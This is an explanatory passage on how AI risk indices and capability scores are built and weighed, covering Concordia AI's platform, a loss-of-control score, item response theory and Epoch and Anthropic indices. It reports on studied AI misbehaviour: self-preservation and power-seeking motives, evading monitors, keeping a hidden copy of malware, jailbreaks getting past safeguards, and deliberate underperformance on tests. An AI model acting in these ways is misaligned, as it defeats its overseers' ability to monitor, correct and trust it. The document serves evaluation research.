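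All of these formulas except the plain product belong to one family, the power mean:

((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The power mean is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity, and the maximum as *p* rises towards infinity. Models A and B swap ranks at about *p* = 0.63. Evaluating the models can't determine whether *p* should be above or below 0.63, because the choice depends on how one thinks capabilities combine to cause harm.

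### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income. The Programme used an arithmetic mean until 2010, when it switched to a geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score on another. A hypothetical country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 with the arithmetic mean and 0.62 with the geometric mean.

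The reasoning does not carry over directly to dangerous capabilities, because a high score is good on the development index but bad on an index of danger. Limiting compensation makes the development index stricter, since high incomes cannot fully offset short lives. It makes an index of danger more lenient, since one low component pulls the whole figure down, as A's uplift trial does. An evaluator who chooses the geometric mean because it sounds cautious may end up with a less cautious index.

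### Mixed rules

A single index can use different formulas at different stages. Under Irregular's rule, a model poses a risk if it meets every required level for at least one combination of capabilities. This works like taking the minimum within each combination and the maximum across combinations. Causal models of attacks similarly distinguish steps that must all succeed from steps that can replace each other.

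For A and B, an evaluator might average the two benchmarks, because both measure knowledge, and then take the geometric mean of that average and a figure for practical help. The practical figure has to come from the trial and the red team. If the evaluator averages those two results as well, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.55. But either the trial or the red team can miss a real effect, which is a reason to take the higher result instead. A then gets 0.65 and B still gets 0.55. This structure is more defensible than a flat average of the four numbers, but the order of A and B still depends on one judgement about how to treat a weak trial result.

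### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Some indices also account for how well a developer has restricted its model. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each domain, and the Risk Index combines them, so a model rates as riskier if it is more capable and its safeguards are weaker.

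The capability benchmarks include Cybench, the cyber part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and parts of LAB-Bench. The safety benchmarks include StrongReject, which tries 31 jailbreak methods on a model, and tests of how often a model refuses harmful questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, Concordia AI also uses MASK, a test of honesty, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

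The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index of any model to date rose 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in all four domains. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three domains, and that of xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than others but had about the same Safety Scores.

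These percentages describe a running maximum, which never falls. It is the right figure for someone who worries that a malicious user will pick the most dangerous model available, but it is a poor guide to the typical model, and it tends to rise as the platform tests more models. Comparing the domains is also risky. The 50% rise in loss of control and the 17% rise in chemistry come from different benchmarks on different scales, so they do not show that the danger grew three times as fast in loss of control as in chemistry.

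Combining capability with safety also makes it harder to tell which of the two changed. The best scores on three of the cyber benchmarks rose over the same year from 68.9 to 88.0, from 55.4 to 91.7 and from 25.0 to 40.0. Their average rose by 47%, while the cyber index rose by 31%. Better safeguards on the most capable models may explain part of the difference. The best scores may also come from different models, and the index may include other benchmarks.

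More recent reports are more alarming. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that misuse safeguards were improving by May 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 of the platform had launched in July. When an index rises that much around a new version, readers need to know how older models score under the new version to separate changes in the models from changes in the measurement.

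### When a low index depends on refusals

A simplified formula shows what happens when an index gives credit for safeguards:

risk index = capability × (1 − safety)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose model E has a capability of 0.90 and refuses 95% of harmful requests, while model F has a capability of 0.40 and refuses half. Multiplying capability by the share of harmful requests answered gives 0.045 for E and 0.20 for F, so E looks more than four times as safe despite being far more capable. That is a fair description for an ordinary user who types a harmful question into a chat window, because F will answer far more often and the user will rarely get access to E's greater knowledge.

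A determined user keeps trying after a refusal. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. However, of two models released only six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Safeguards therefore make a difference, but a refusal rate on a fixed set of questions does not measure how much work an attacker would need.

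Developers can also release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and modify it. Users can then retrain the model to stop refusing, so its Safety Score measures only its behaviour at release. The table shows the simplified index for E and F in each case.

| Situation (invented figures) | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work as tested | 0.045 | 0.20 |
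| Attackers get past safeguards half the time | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Users remove safeguards from released weights | 0.90 | 0.40 |

E's index rises tenfold if its refusal rate drops to 50% and twentyfold if it stops refusing, and either change reverses the order of the two models. Concordia AI's first report found open-weight and proprietary models broadly similar in capability and safety, except that open-weight models scored notably lower in biology and most of the strongest models were proprietary. But an open-weight model and a proprietary model with the same index do not pose the same risk, because the proprietary model's developer can still tighten its safeguards or cut off access.

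Small errors in the Safety Score matter most when safeguards look strongest. If E's true refusal rate is between 92% and 98%, its index is between 0.018 and 0.072, a fourfold range. The choice of test also matters. In Concordia AI's first report, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful biology prompts on one benchmark, but only 15% passed that mark on another. Averaging the two would let a high refusal rate on one benchmark offset a low rate on the other. Attackers can choose whichever wording works, so the lowest score is usually more relevant for safeguards.

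*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* treats the same evidence very differently, multiplying a safety score by a model's lack of capability. With equal weights on the two, E gets 31 out of 100 and F gets 55, where a higher score is more reassuring. The simplified risk index shows danger only when capability is high and safeguards are weak, whereas the dashboard's formula gives a reassuring score only when capability is low and safeguards are strong. The dashboard's formula is safer when safeguards might fail, but if capability is weighted heavily, improving the safeguards barely raises the score.

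It therefore makes sense to publish the capability figure next to the combined one, and to recompute the combined figure under a skilled attack. For a model with open weights, the risk indicator should probably be based on the capability figure.

Concordia AI also compares models without a formula, by identifying those for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. It calls this group the Risk Pareto Frontier. Models E and F would both be on it, since E is more capable and F is less safe. Most of the models on the real frontier were reasoning models. The method picks out the models that deserve attention without deciding how to weigh capability against safety, but it doesn't rank the models within the group or set a threshold.

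### A score for loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside effective human control, and regaining that control is very difficult or impossible. Because researchers cannot wait for this to happen before measuring it, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a score from smaller tests in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They adapt three factors for AI systems from the idea in criminology that people do harm when they have the motivation, the ability and little to stop them.

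Misaligned motive covers five tendencies in a model: exploring beyond its assigned task, protecting its own continued operation, seeking power, favouring AI over people, and pleasing users at the expense of truth or safety. Harm-enabling capability covers autonomous work, hacking, and knowledge and skills related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring evasion covers five aspects of whether a model recognises that it is being monitored and can keep misbehaving undetected.

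Huang and colleagues compute the score in four steps:

1. They run 29 tasks and put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier.
2. They average the tasks within each of the 13 aspects.
3. They average the aspects within each factor, which gives *M* for motive, *C* for capability and *E* for evasion.
4. They multiply the factors: LoC = *M* × *C* × *E*.

Multiplying the three factors reflects the claim that loss of control requires all of them. A model with a strong misaligned motive and great skill remains controllable if it cannot escape its monitors, and a model that easily evades monitors can do little harm without skill. An arithmetic mean would not reflect this. Factors of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 have the same mean as three factors of 0.5, but a lower product (0.08 compared with 0.125).

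Thirteen frontier models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Huang and colleagues describe these scores as below a substantial level that may enable loss of control. But they have no observed losses of control to compare the scores with, so the scale has no known danger point. Multiplying also makes the scores look small, since three factors of 0.55 produce 0.17, the highest score in the set.

Averaging within each factor is harder to justify than multiplying the factors together. One misaligned motive may be enough to start trouble, which is a reason to use the maximum instead. A model that scores 0.80 on self-preservation and 0.10 on the other four motives gets an *M* of 0.24, while a model that scores 0.30 on all five gets 0.30 and looks riskier. Averaging capability scores has a similar problem, because hacking skill and weapons knowledge are alternative routes to harm, while an unsupervised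 system needs some autonomy to use either.

In the evasion factor, models averaged 0.71 on recognising the situation, but only 0.18 and 0.21 on two of the aspects that involve acting against monitoring. If a system must both notice a monitor and act against it, averaging lets a high score for noticing make up for low scores for acting.

Multiplying the factors also discards information. Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, and MiniMax-M2.5 had comparable overall scores but very different combinations of the three factors. Someone deciding what to fix in either model would need to know the individual factors.

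### How much the validation shows

Huang and colleagues tested their score against 400 simulated cases in closed environments. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as an agent competing with another program for memory or helping to train a new model, and made 20 versions of each. A case counted as a failure only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and the monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

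Across the 13 models, the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the average failure rates. Treating each model in each scenario separately gives 260 pairs of scores and failure rates, and the correlation across these pairs was 0.57, or about 32% of the variation. Within the four groups of scenarios, the correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

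Part of the agreement comes from the design. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the list of 13 aspects, and each of the 260 scores uses exactly the three aspects that define its scenario. The definition of failure also requires the model to evade a monitor, so the evasion factor in the score ought to predict failure.

The result was still not guaranteed, because the component tasks are mostly questions and short exercises, and a model that picks a power-seeking answer in a multiple-choice test might not seek power when it has tools and a long task. The correlations are evidence that behaviour in the component tasks carries over to longer simulations, but not that real losses of control would require the same three factors, since Huang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to require them.

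The simulations may also measure a model's tendency to follow bad instructions, in addition to its own motives. In the published example about a malware sample, the agent's instructions told it to keep a hidden copy before deleting the original, so a model that did this was following a bad instruction. This is a real danger, but it is closer to misuse than to an AI system pursuing its own aims. A model might also score high on several component tests because it obeys whatever it reads.

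The sample of 13 models is also small. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. But five of them are versions of Qwen, and the 13 come from only eight developers. With eight independent data points, the interval would widen to between about 0.33 and 0.97. The 260 pairs add less information than 260 independent pairs would, because they reuse the same 13 models and 20 scenarios. Each failure rate also comes from only 20 cases, so a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Without that noise, the correlation of 0.57 would probably be higher.

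The data also don't show that multiplying is the best formula, because Huang and colleagues report correlations only for the product and don't compare it with the arithmetic mean of the three factors or with capability alone. They do note that ranking models by capability would give a different order from ranking them by risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the simulations. This supports including more than capability, but it doesn't settle whether to add or multiply the factors. They acknowledge that using the product leaves the finer interactions between factors unexplored.

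They call their validation prospective, meaning that the score predicts failures before they happen, but they measured the scores and the failures on the same models in one study. A stricter test would fix the tasks and the formula now, then predict the failure rates of models not yet released.

Experiments with one model, Qwen3.5-27B, give somewhat stronger evidence that the factors matter, because Huang and colleagues changed them directly. They retrained the model on the three motives where it scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell from 0.32 to 0.25. Training on all five motives had the same effect on the failure rate but reduced general ability more. The average on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 83.5, compared with 85.7 after the targeted training. The targeting relied on the separate aspect scores, because the overall score could not have shown which motives to train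 on.

Giving a monitor information about where the model was most likely to evade it lowered the failure rate from 0.32 to 0.30 without retraining. If the effects of the two measures multiply, as the formula implies, using both should lower the rate to about 0.23. Adding the two reductions also predicts 0.23, and the observed rate was 0.22.

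## Estimating one underlying ability from many tests

Comparing models by an average or a product requires giving every model the same tests and deciding how much each test counts. Item response theory relaxes both requirements by estimating an underlying ability. Psychologists developed it to compare students who had taken different exams.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The theory starts with a single question. Weak models nearly always get it wrong and strong models nearly always get it right. In between, the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve, which the two-parameter logistic model describes:

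P(correct) = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *θ* is the AI model's ability. The question's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, *a*, sets how steep the curve is around that point. On a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model with an ability of 1 answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 answers correctly 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of which model is better.

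The analyst starts with only a record of which models got which questions right. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most likely. These estimates depend on each other, because a question counts as hard if able models miss it, and a model counts as able if it answers hard questions. But 50 models and 100 questions give 5,000 answers and only 250 unknowns, so the data are usually enough to estimate them all.

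The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every question the same discrimination, while the three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared these versions on eight benchmarks of how safely models behave. The data ruled out equal discrimination for every benchmark. The guessing floor improved the fit on only one, and only by the more lenient of two criteria.

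A question provides *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*) units of information about a model, where *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This amount is largest when *P* is 50% and only about a fifth as large at 95%, so an evaluator learns little by giving strong models easy questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also chose each question based on the answers so far. About ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of running them by 97–99%.

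### One scale for whole benchmarks

Developers usually publish one percentage per benchmark, not the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues therefore apply the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. If *C* = 2, *D* = 1 and *α* = 1, the expected score is σ(1), or 73%. A model with *C* = 1 would score 50% on the same benchmark. The slope depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, and the curve is steep.

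The formula can also compare models that took different tests, as long as some other model took both. Suppose three invented models have these scores, and both tests have a slope of 1:

| Model (invented figures) | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 73% | not taken |
| H | not taken | 27% |
| J | 88% | 50% |

J scored 88% on Test 1, which places it two units above that test's difficulty, and 50% on Test 2, which places it level with that test. Test 2 is therefore two units harder than Test 1. G scored 73% on Test 1, which places it one unit above that test's difficulty. H scored 27% on Test 2, which places it one unit below Test 2 and so also one unit above Test 1. G and H therefore have the same estimated ability. This estimate depends on J's scores. If J's true score on Test 2 were 60%, Test 2 would be only 1.6 units harder than Test 1, and H would rank below G.

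The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference *C* − *D*, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope does not change the scores either. The analyst has to fix the scale by choosing anchors. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense about ambiguous sentences, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16, and GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, at 2.65. These numbers are meaningful only in comparison with each other. For example, o1-mini is above GPT-4 by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

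They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete grid would hold. The fit minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation (*R*² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so the figures would probably be lower for new results.

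Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with an outside measure, the time horizons estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a set success rate. Capability on the combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. The median was 62% among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

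The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest tests. When every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overstates the difficulty. Designers of dangerous capability tests often want tests that current models fail, and the difficulty of such tests will be poorly known until some model starts to pass them.

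### How the fit sets the weights

This method weights the tests even though nobody assigns the weights. In the two-parameter model, each test's weight is its slope. If two AI models have taken the same tests, the one with the larger sum of slope × score gets the higher ability estimate, regardless of how difficult the tests are.

If all four components have the same slope, model A from the earlier table ranks above model B, as it does under the arithmetic mean. B ranks above A only if the slopes of the uplift trial and the red-team rating are more than about 1.4 times those of the two benchmarks.

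A test gets a steep slope if its scores rise quickly with the ability that all the tests share. The fit therefore weights tests by their agreement with the other tests, not by their relevance to harm. When most of the tests are knowledge benchmarks, the shared ability will be close to knowledge, and a trial that follows a different pattern will get a shallow slope and little influence. The analyst still affects the weights by deciding which tests to include, and splitting one benchmark into two has the effect described earlier.

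### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure:

1. Start with wide, flat assumptions about each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty.
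2. Assume that actual scores scatter around the curve, and estimate the size of that scatter separately for each benchmark. The scatter is largest at a score of 50%. If the standard deviation there is 10 percentage points, it is 6 points at a score of 90%.
3. Find the range of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are consistent with the scores.
4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.
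5. Report the average of each model's range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

The two anchor models have no interval, because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. A model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

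| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an index of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply when their ability is near its difficulty, but hardly at all when their ability is well above it. A model that improved from 170 to 180 on the index would gain about 6 percentage points on WeirdML but only half a point on ARC-AGI. A benchmark's influence on the index therefore depends on the model's ability, unlike in an index with fixed weights.

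Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing on such a scale, as they do with IQ. This seems right, because a different S-shaped curve could fit much the same scores and put different distances between the models. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps, and a threshold such as "ten points above the last model" depends on those gaps.

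Epoch AI lists other limits. Developers may publish only their best scores, which Epoch offsets with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers may also train for particular benchmarks. Because Epoch fits all the data together, a model's value can change when results for other models are added.

### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

A single capability number is a fair summary only if one underlying ability explains most of the results. Factor analysis can test this by measuring how strongly scores on different tests correlate across many models, then working out how few unobserved abilities, called factors, could produce those correlations.

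One ability explains much of the variation in test scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) took 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests had in common.

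It is less clear what that factor represents. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied factor analysis to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models of many sizes, and found a dominant factor that appeared to reflect model size. Such a factor adds little, because evaluators can look up a model's size. According to Zhu, the factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on unseen tests better than estimates based on scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its performance.

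Developers rarely publish the sizes of their newest commercial models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date accounted for about half of the variation in his largest factor. Removing the effect of date reduced the factor's share by 14.9 points, to just under 60%. This was just short of the 15-point drop he had set in advance as the threshold for a strong date effect. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which alone produces much of the correlation among test scores.

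*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. One test was how well each structure predicted held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general ability scored 0.90. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95 and reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better. The two structures that let the separate abilities correlate with each other reproduced those correlations at least as well, but scored only 0.73 and 0.77 on the held-back answers, which suggests that they had fitted noise.

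In every structure they tried, Hardy and colleagues found groups of questions that remained correlated after accounting for the abilities. Item response theory assumes that no such correlation remains. Ten questions about the same laboratory procedure, for example, may provide little more evidence than two or three. If the analyst treats them as ten independent questions, the estimated ability will look more precise than it is.

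Zhu's study tested whether four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work measure something that its other eight do not. Under the rule he had fixed in advance, the four did not form a separate factor. But when he left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors predicted the professional benchmarks better than one did. The improvement was modest, about 4% of the variation in scores, and it reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees. It also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, so a single index loses some information about both groups.

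The result is very different for safety benchmarks, which measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth, not whether they have dangerous capabilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability on each of eight such benchmarks for 134 models. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in those abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three factors were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that did well on two of the refusal tests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), so these results would partly cancel out in a general safety score. An indicator that combines capability with safeguards, as Concordia AI's does, should therefore not use a single latent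 score for both.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch AI's index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It treats each configuration of a model, such as with or without extended reasoning, as a separate model.

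The index bears on one decision: whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research so much that two years of progress happen in one. Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its models and drops any model that did not improve on its predecessors. It then plots capability against time and fits two straight lines, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives a ratio, where 2 means that capability rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic intends this as a test that can rule out acceleration, because AI cannot be making capability rise faster if it is not rising faster than before.

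With Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models served as the breakpoint. The test had therefore ruled nothing out, and Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Interviews with the staff involved attributed the identifiable gains to human research.
- The index looks backward, so any acceleration would be the work of earlier models and not of Mythos Preview.
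- Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but by Anthropic's estimate this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on computing power.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions turned out to be smaller on inspection.

Anthropic acknowledges that the interviews are its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. The index thus prompted a closer look, and people used their judgement to decide the question.

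Anthropic acknowledges serious limits. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the estimate of its ability is imprecise. Few evaluations link the internal and public results, so Anthropic's figures are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The trend lines are based on few models. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Its error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the result depends on particular tests in the collection, but not how it would change if Anthropic added kinds of test it does not run.

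The choice of benchmarks appears to matter. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's public index. The two indices use different sets of benchmarks, though part of the difference in results may come from the periods compared, because the public index already had a faster trend from early 2024.

### Can general capability stand for danger?

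There is a reasonable case for using a general capability score as a measure of danger. Scores on tests of different skills correlate strongly, so a model that is much better overall is probably also better at helping someone grow a virus or attack a network. Almost every important model already has a general score, so using it requires no extra testing.

But despite this correlation, a model can score much higher on a dangerous capability test than its general capability predicts. Suppose scores on a biology test have a standard deviation of 0.20 across models, and general capability accounts for 71% of the variation, as it did on the average benchmark in Ho and colleagues' data. The remaining variation then has a standard deviation of about 0.11. If a model's general score predicts 0.50 on the biology test, its actual score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71. If the threshold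 is 0.60, the general score is not enough to tell which side of it the model is on.

Specialised models are the clearest exceptions. Epoch AI notes that they may have a low index despite being very capable in their own field. Ho and colleagues found milder specialisation among general-purpose models: Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models did the reverse. A small model trained on virology papers could have a modest general score and still be the most dangerous one available to an attacker. If a developer removed such papers from a very capable model's training data, the general score would overstate the danger.

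The strong correlations also come largely from comparing old or small models with new, large ones. Someone deciding about a release usually compares the new model with others of about the same date and size. The studies by Zhu and Kearns suggest that tests agree considerably less among such models, so the general score is a weaker guide when the decision is close.

Anthropic does not use its index to measure danger from weapons or hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes separately that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and it assesses hacking through a dedicated set of evaluations. A general score is more useful for deciding when to run the expensive tests and how many to run. A large jump is a good reason to run them early, and a model that scores well below others already judged safe probably needs fewer, provided nobody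 has specialised it.

### A latent score for hacking

A score for a single domain avoids some of these problems. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that domain. The general index contains almost no hacking tests, so for its Cyber ECI, Epoch AI added 34 of them and refitted everything together.

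Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this with an earlier version of the index, built from about fifteen benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5). The two had looked alike because both scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, and because some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The index could show the difference because it linked the old tests to newer, harder ones.

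Building such a score takes a lot of judgement. Epoch AI had to decide the highest achievable result on some benchmarks. For ExploitGym, it used 65%, because the test's designers estimated that only 60–70% of the software flaws could be exploited as the task required. Any figure of 50% or more gave nearly the same results. The benchmarks also define success differently. Some count a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8 or 16 attempts works, which gives higher scores. This isn't a problem as long as each benchmark applies the same rule to every model, because a more lenient rule then only makes that benchmark easier.

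In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. This is probably among the most alarming findings about the model, but Epoch AI left it out because the index is calculated from the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published. The benchmarks in the index also mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Top models already scored near the maximum on every test of finding flaws in source code, so the score covers only part of what an attacker needs.

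The biggest drawback for risk monitoring is that Epoch AI scales every domain score to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. As a result, the scores cannot show a regulator whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability over the years, though they can still reveal a sudden jump by one model or a developer whose models are unusually good at hacking.

### What a biology score would need

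Estimating a latent biology score would first require models that have taken several of the same tests. This is easy to arrange for benchmarks but harder for uplift trials, because each trial usually involves a different model, task and group of volunteers. If researchers tested model A in a trial on recovering a virus and model B in a trial on growing bacteria, the results would not show which task was harder. Both trials could include the same older model as a reference, as J was in the earlier example. With 80 volunteers per group, adding this third group would raise the number of volunteers in each trial from 160 to 240.

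The analyst would also need results for individual questions, because average scores can hide differences between models. Two models can both score 60% on a biology benchmark, one by answering all the easy recall questions and the other by answering harder questions about failed experiments. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes a combined mathematics index that Epoch AI already computes from answers to individual questions.

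Answers to individual questions can also reveal a model that underperforms on purpose. If a model misses easy questions but answers hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable at any level of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious on part of a refusal test. This kind of check caught at least 80% of those cases, with false alarms on 10% of normal models. It detected only selective changes. A model that did slightly worse on everything would look like a weaker model, and an evaluator would need its earlier results to notice.

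The main obstacle is the small number of models. Studies of people often have thousands of test-takers, but an AI evaluator may have results from only a few dozen models, which makes estimates for individual questions unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 questions that seemed most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that limit extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%, but the remaining loss is still a concern for a biology test with far fewer models.

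Uplift trials fit this method better than they fit a weighted index. The logistic curve uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so the earlier finding of 4.7 times the odds converts directly to a gain of 1.55. Log-odds also account for the unaided success rate, so a rise from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, while a rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of only 0.41. If volunteers without a model succeed 20% of the time, A's gain is 0.23 and B's is 0.98. But the analyst needs trials on several models to connect these gains to ability. Some line always passes exactly through two points, so A and B alone could not show whether the relationship holds.

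Red-team ratings need an extra term for each rater's strictness, because otherwise a lenient rater would make a model look more capable than it is. The analyst can estimate this term if the same raters score several models, or if several raters score the same one. Because a red-team rating is a lower bound, the analyst can enter it as a minimum. Model A's red-team result then becomes "at least 0.45", and the fit can place its ability higher if the other evidence supports that.

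Knowledge and practical help may still turn out to be two abilities, as Model A's results suggest. A single biology score would then hide the difference, just as an average does. An evaluator could check this with Zhu's method of leaving one test out. They would estimate biological ability from the benchmarks and red-team ratings alone, use that estimate to predict the results of uplift trials, and see whether it does better than a general capability score. Only a handful of trials have been published, so the comparison would have a wide margin of error for now.

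## Feeding several results into a risk model

A latent score can show that one AI model knows more biology than another, but a regulator also needs to know how many attacks to expect and how much harm they would do. A risk model can estimate these by listing the steps from a capability to a harm and giving each step a probability or a quantity. Each evaluation result is evidence about a particular step, so its influence depends on its place in the causal chain rather than on an assigned weight. The output is the probability of a specified harm or an expected loss, not an index.

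### SaferAI's six steps

The method that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI is probably the most fully worked-out example. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, then keep the realistic combinations in which AI is likely to matter. For hacking, the categories they started from allow 560 combinations.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. These are the four factors described earlier (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage), with the chance of success divided into the steps of the attack.
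3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the value of every parameter when attackers get no real help from AI. This relies on incident reports, crime statistics and expert review.
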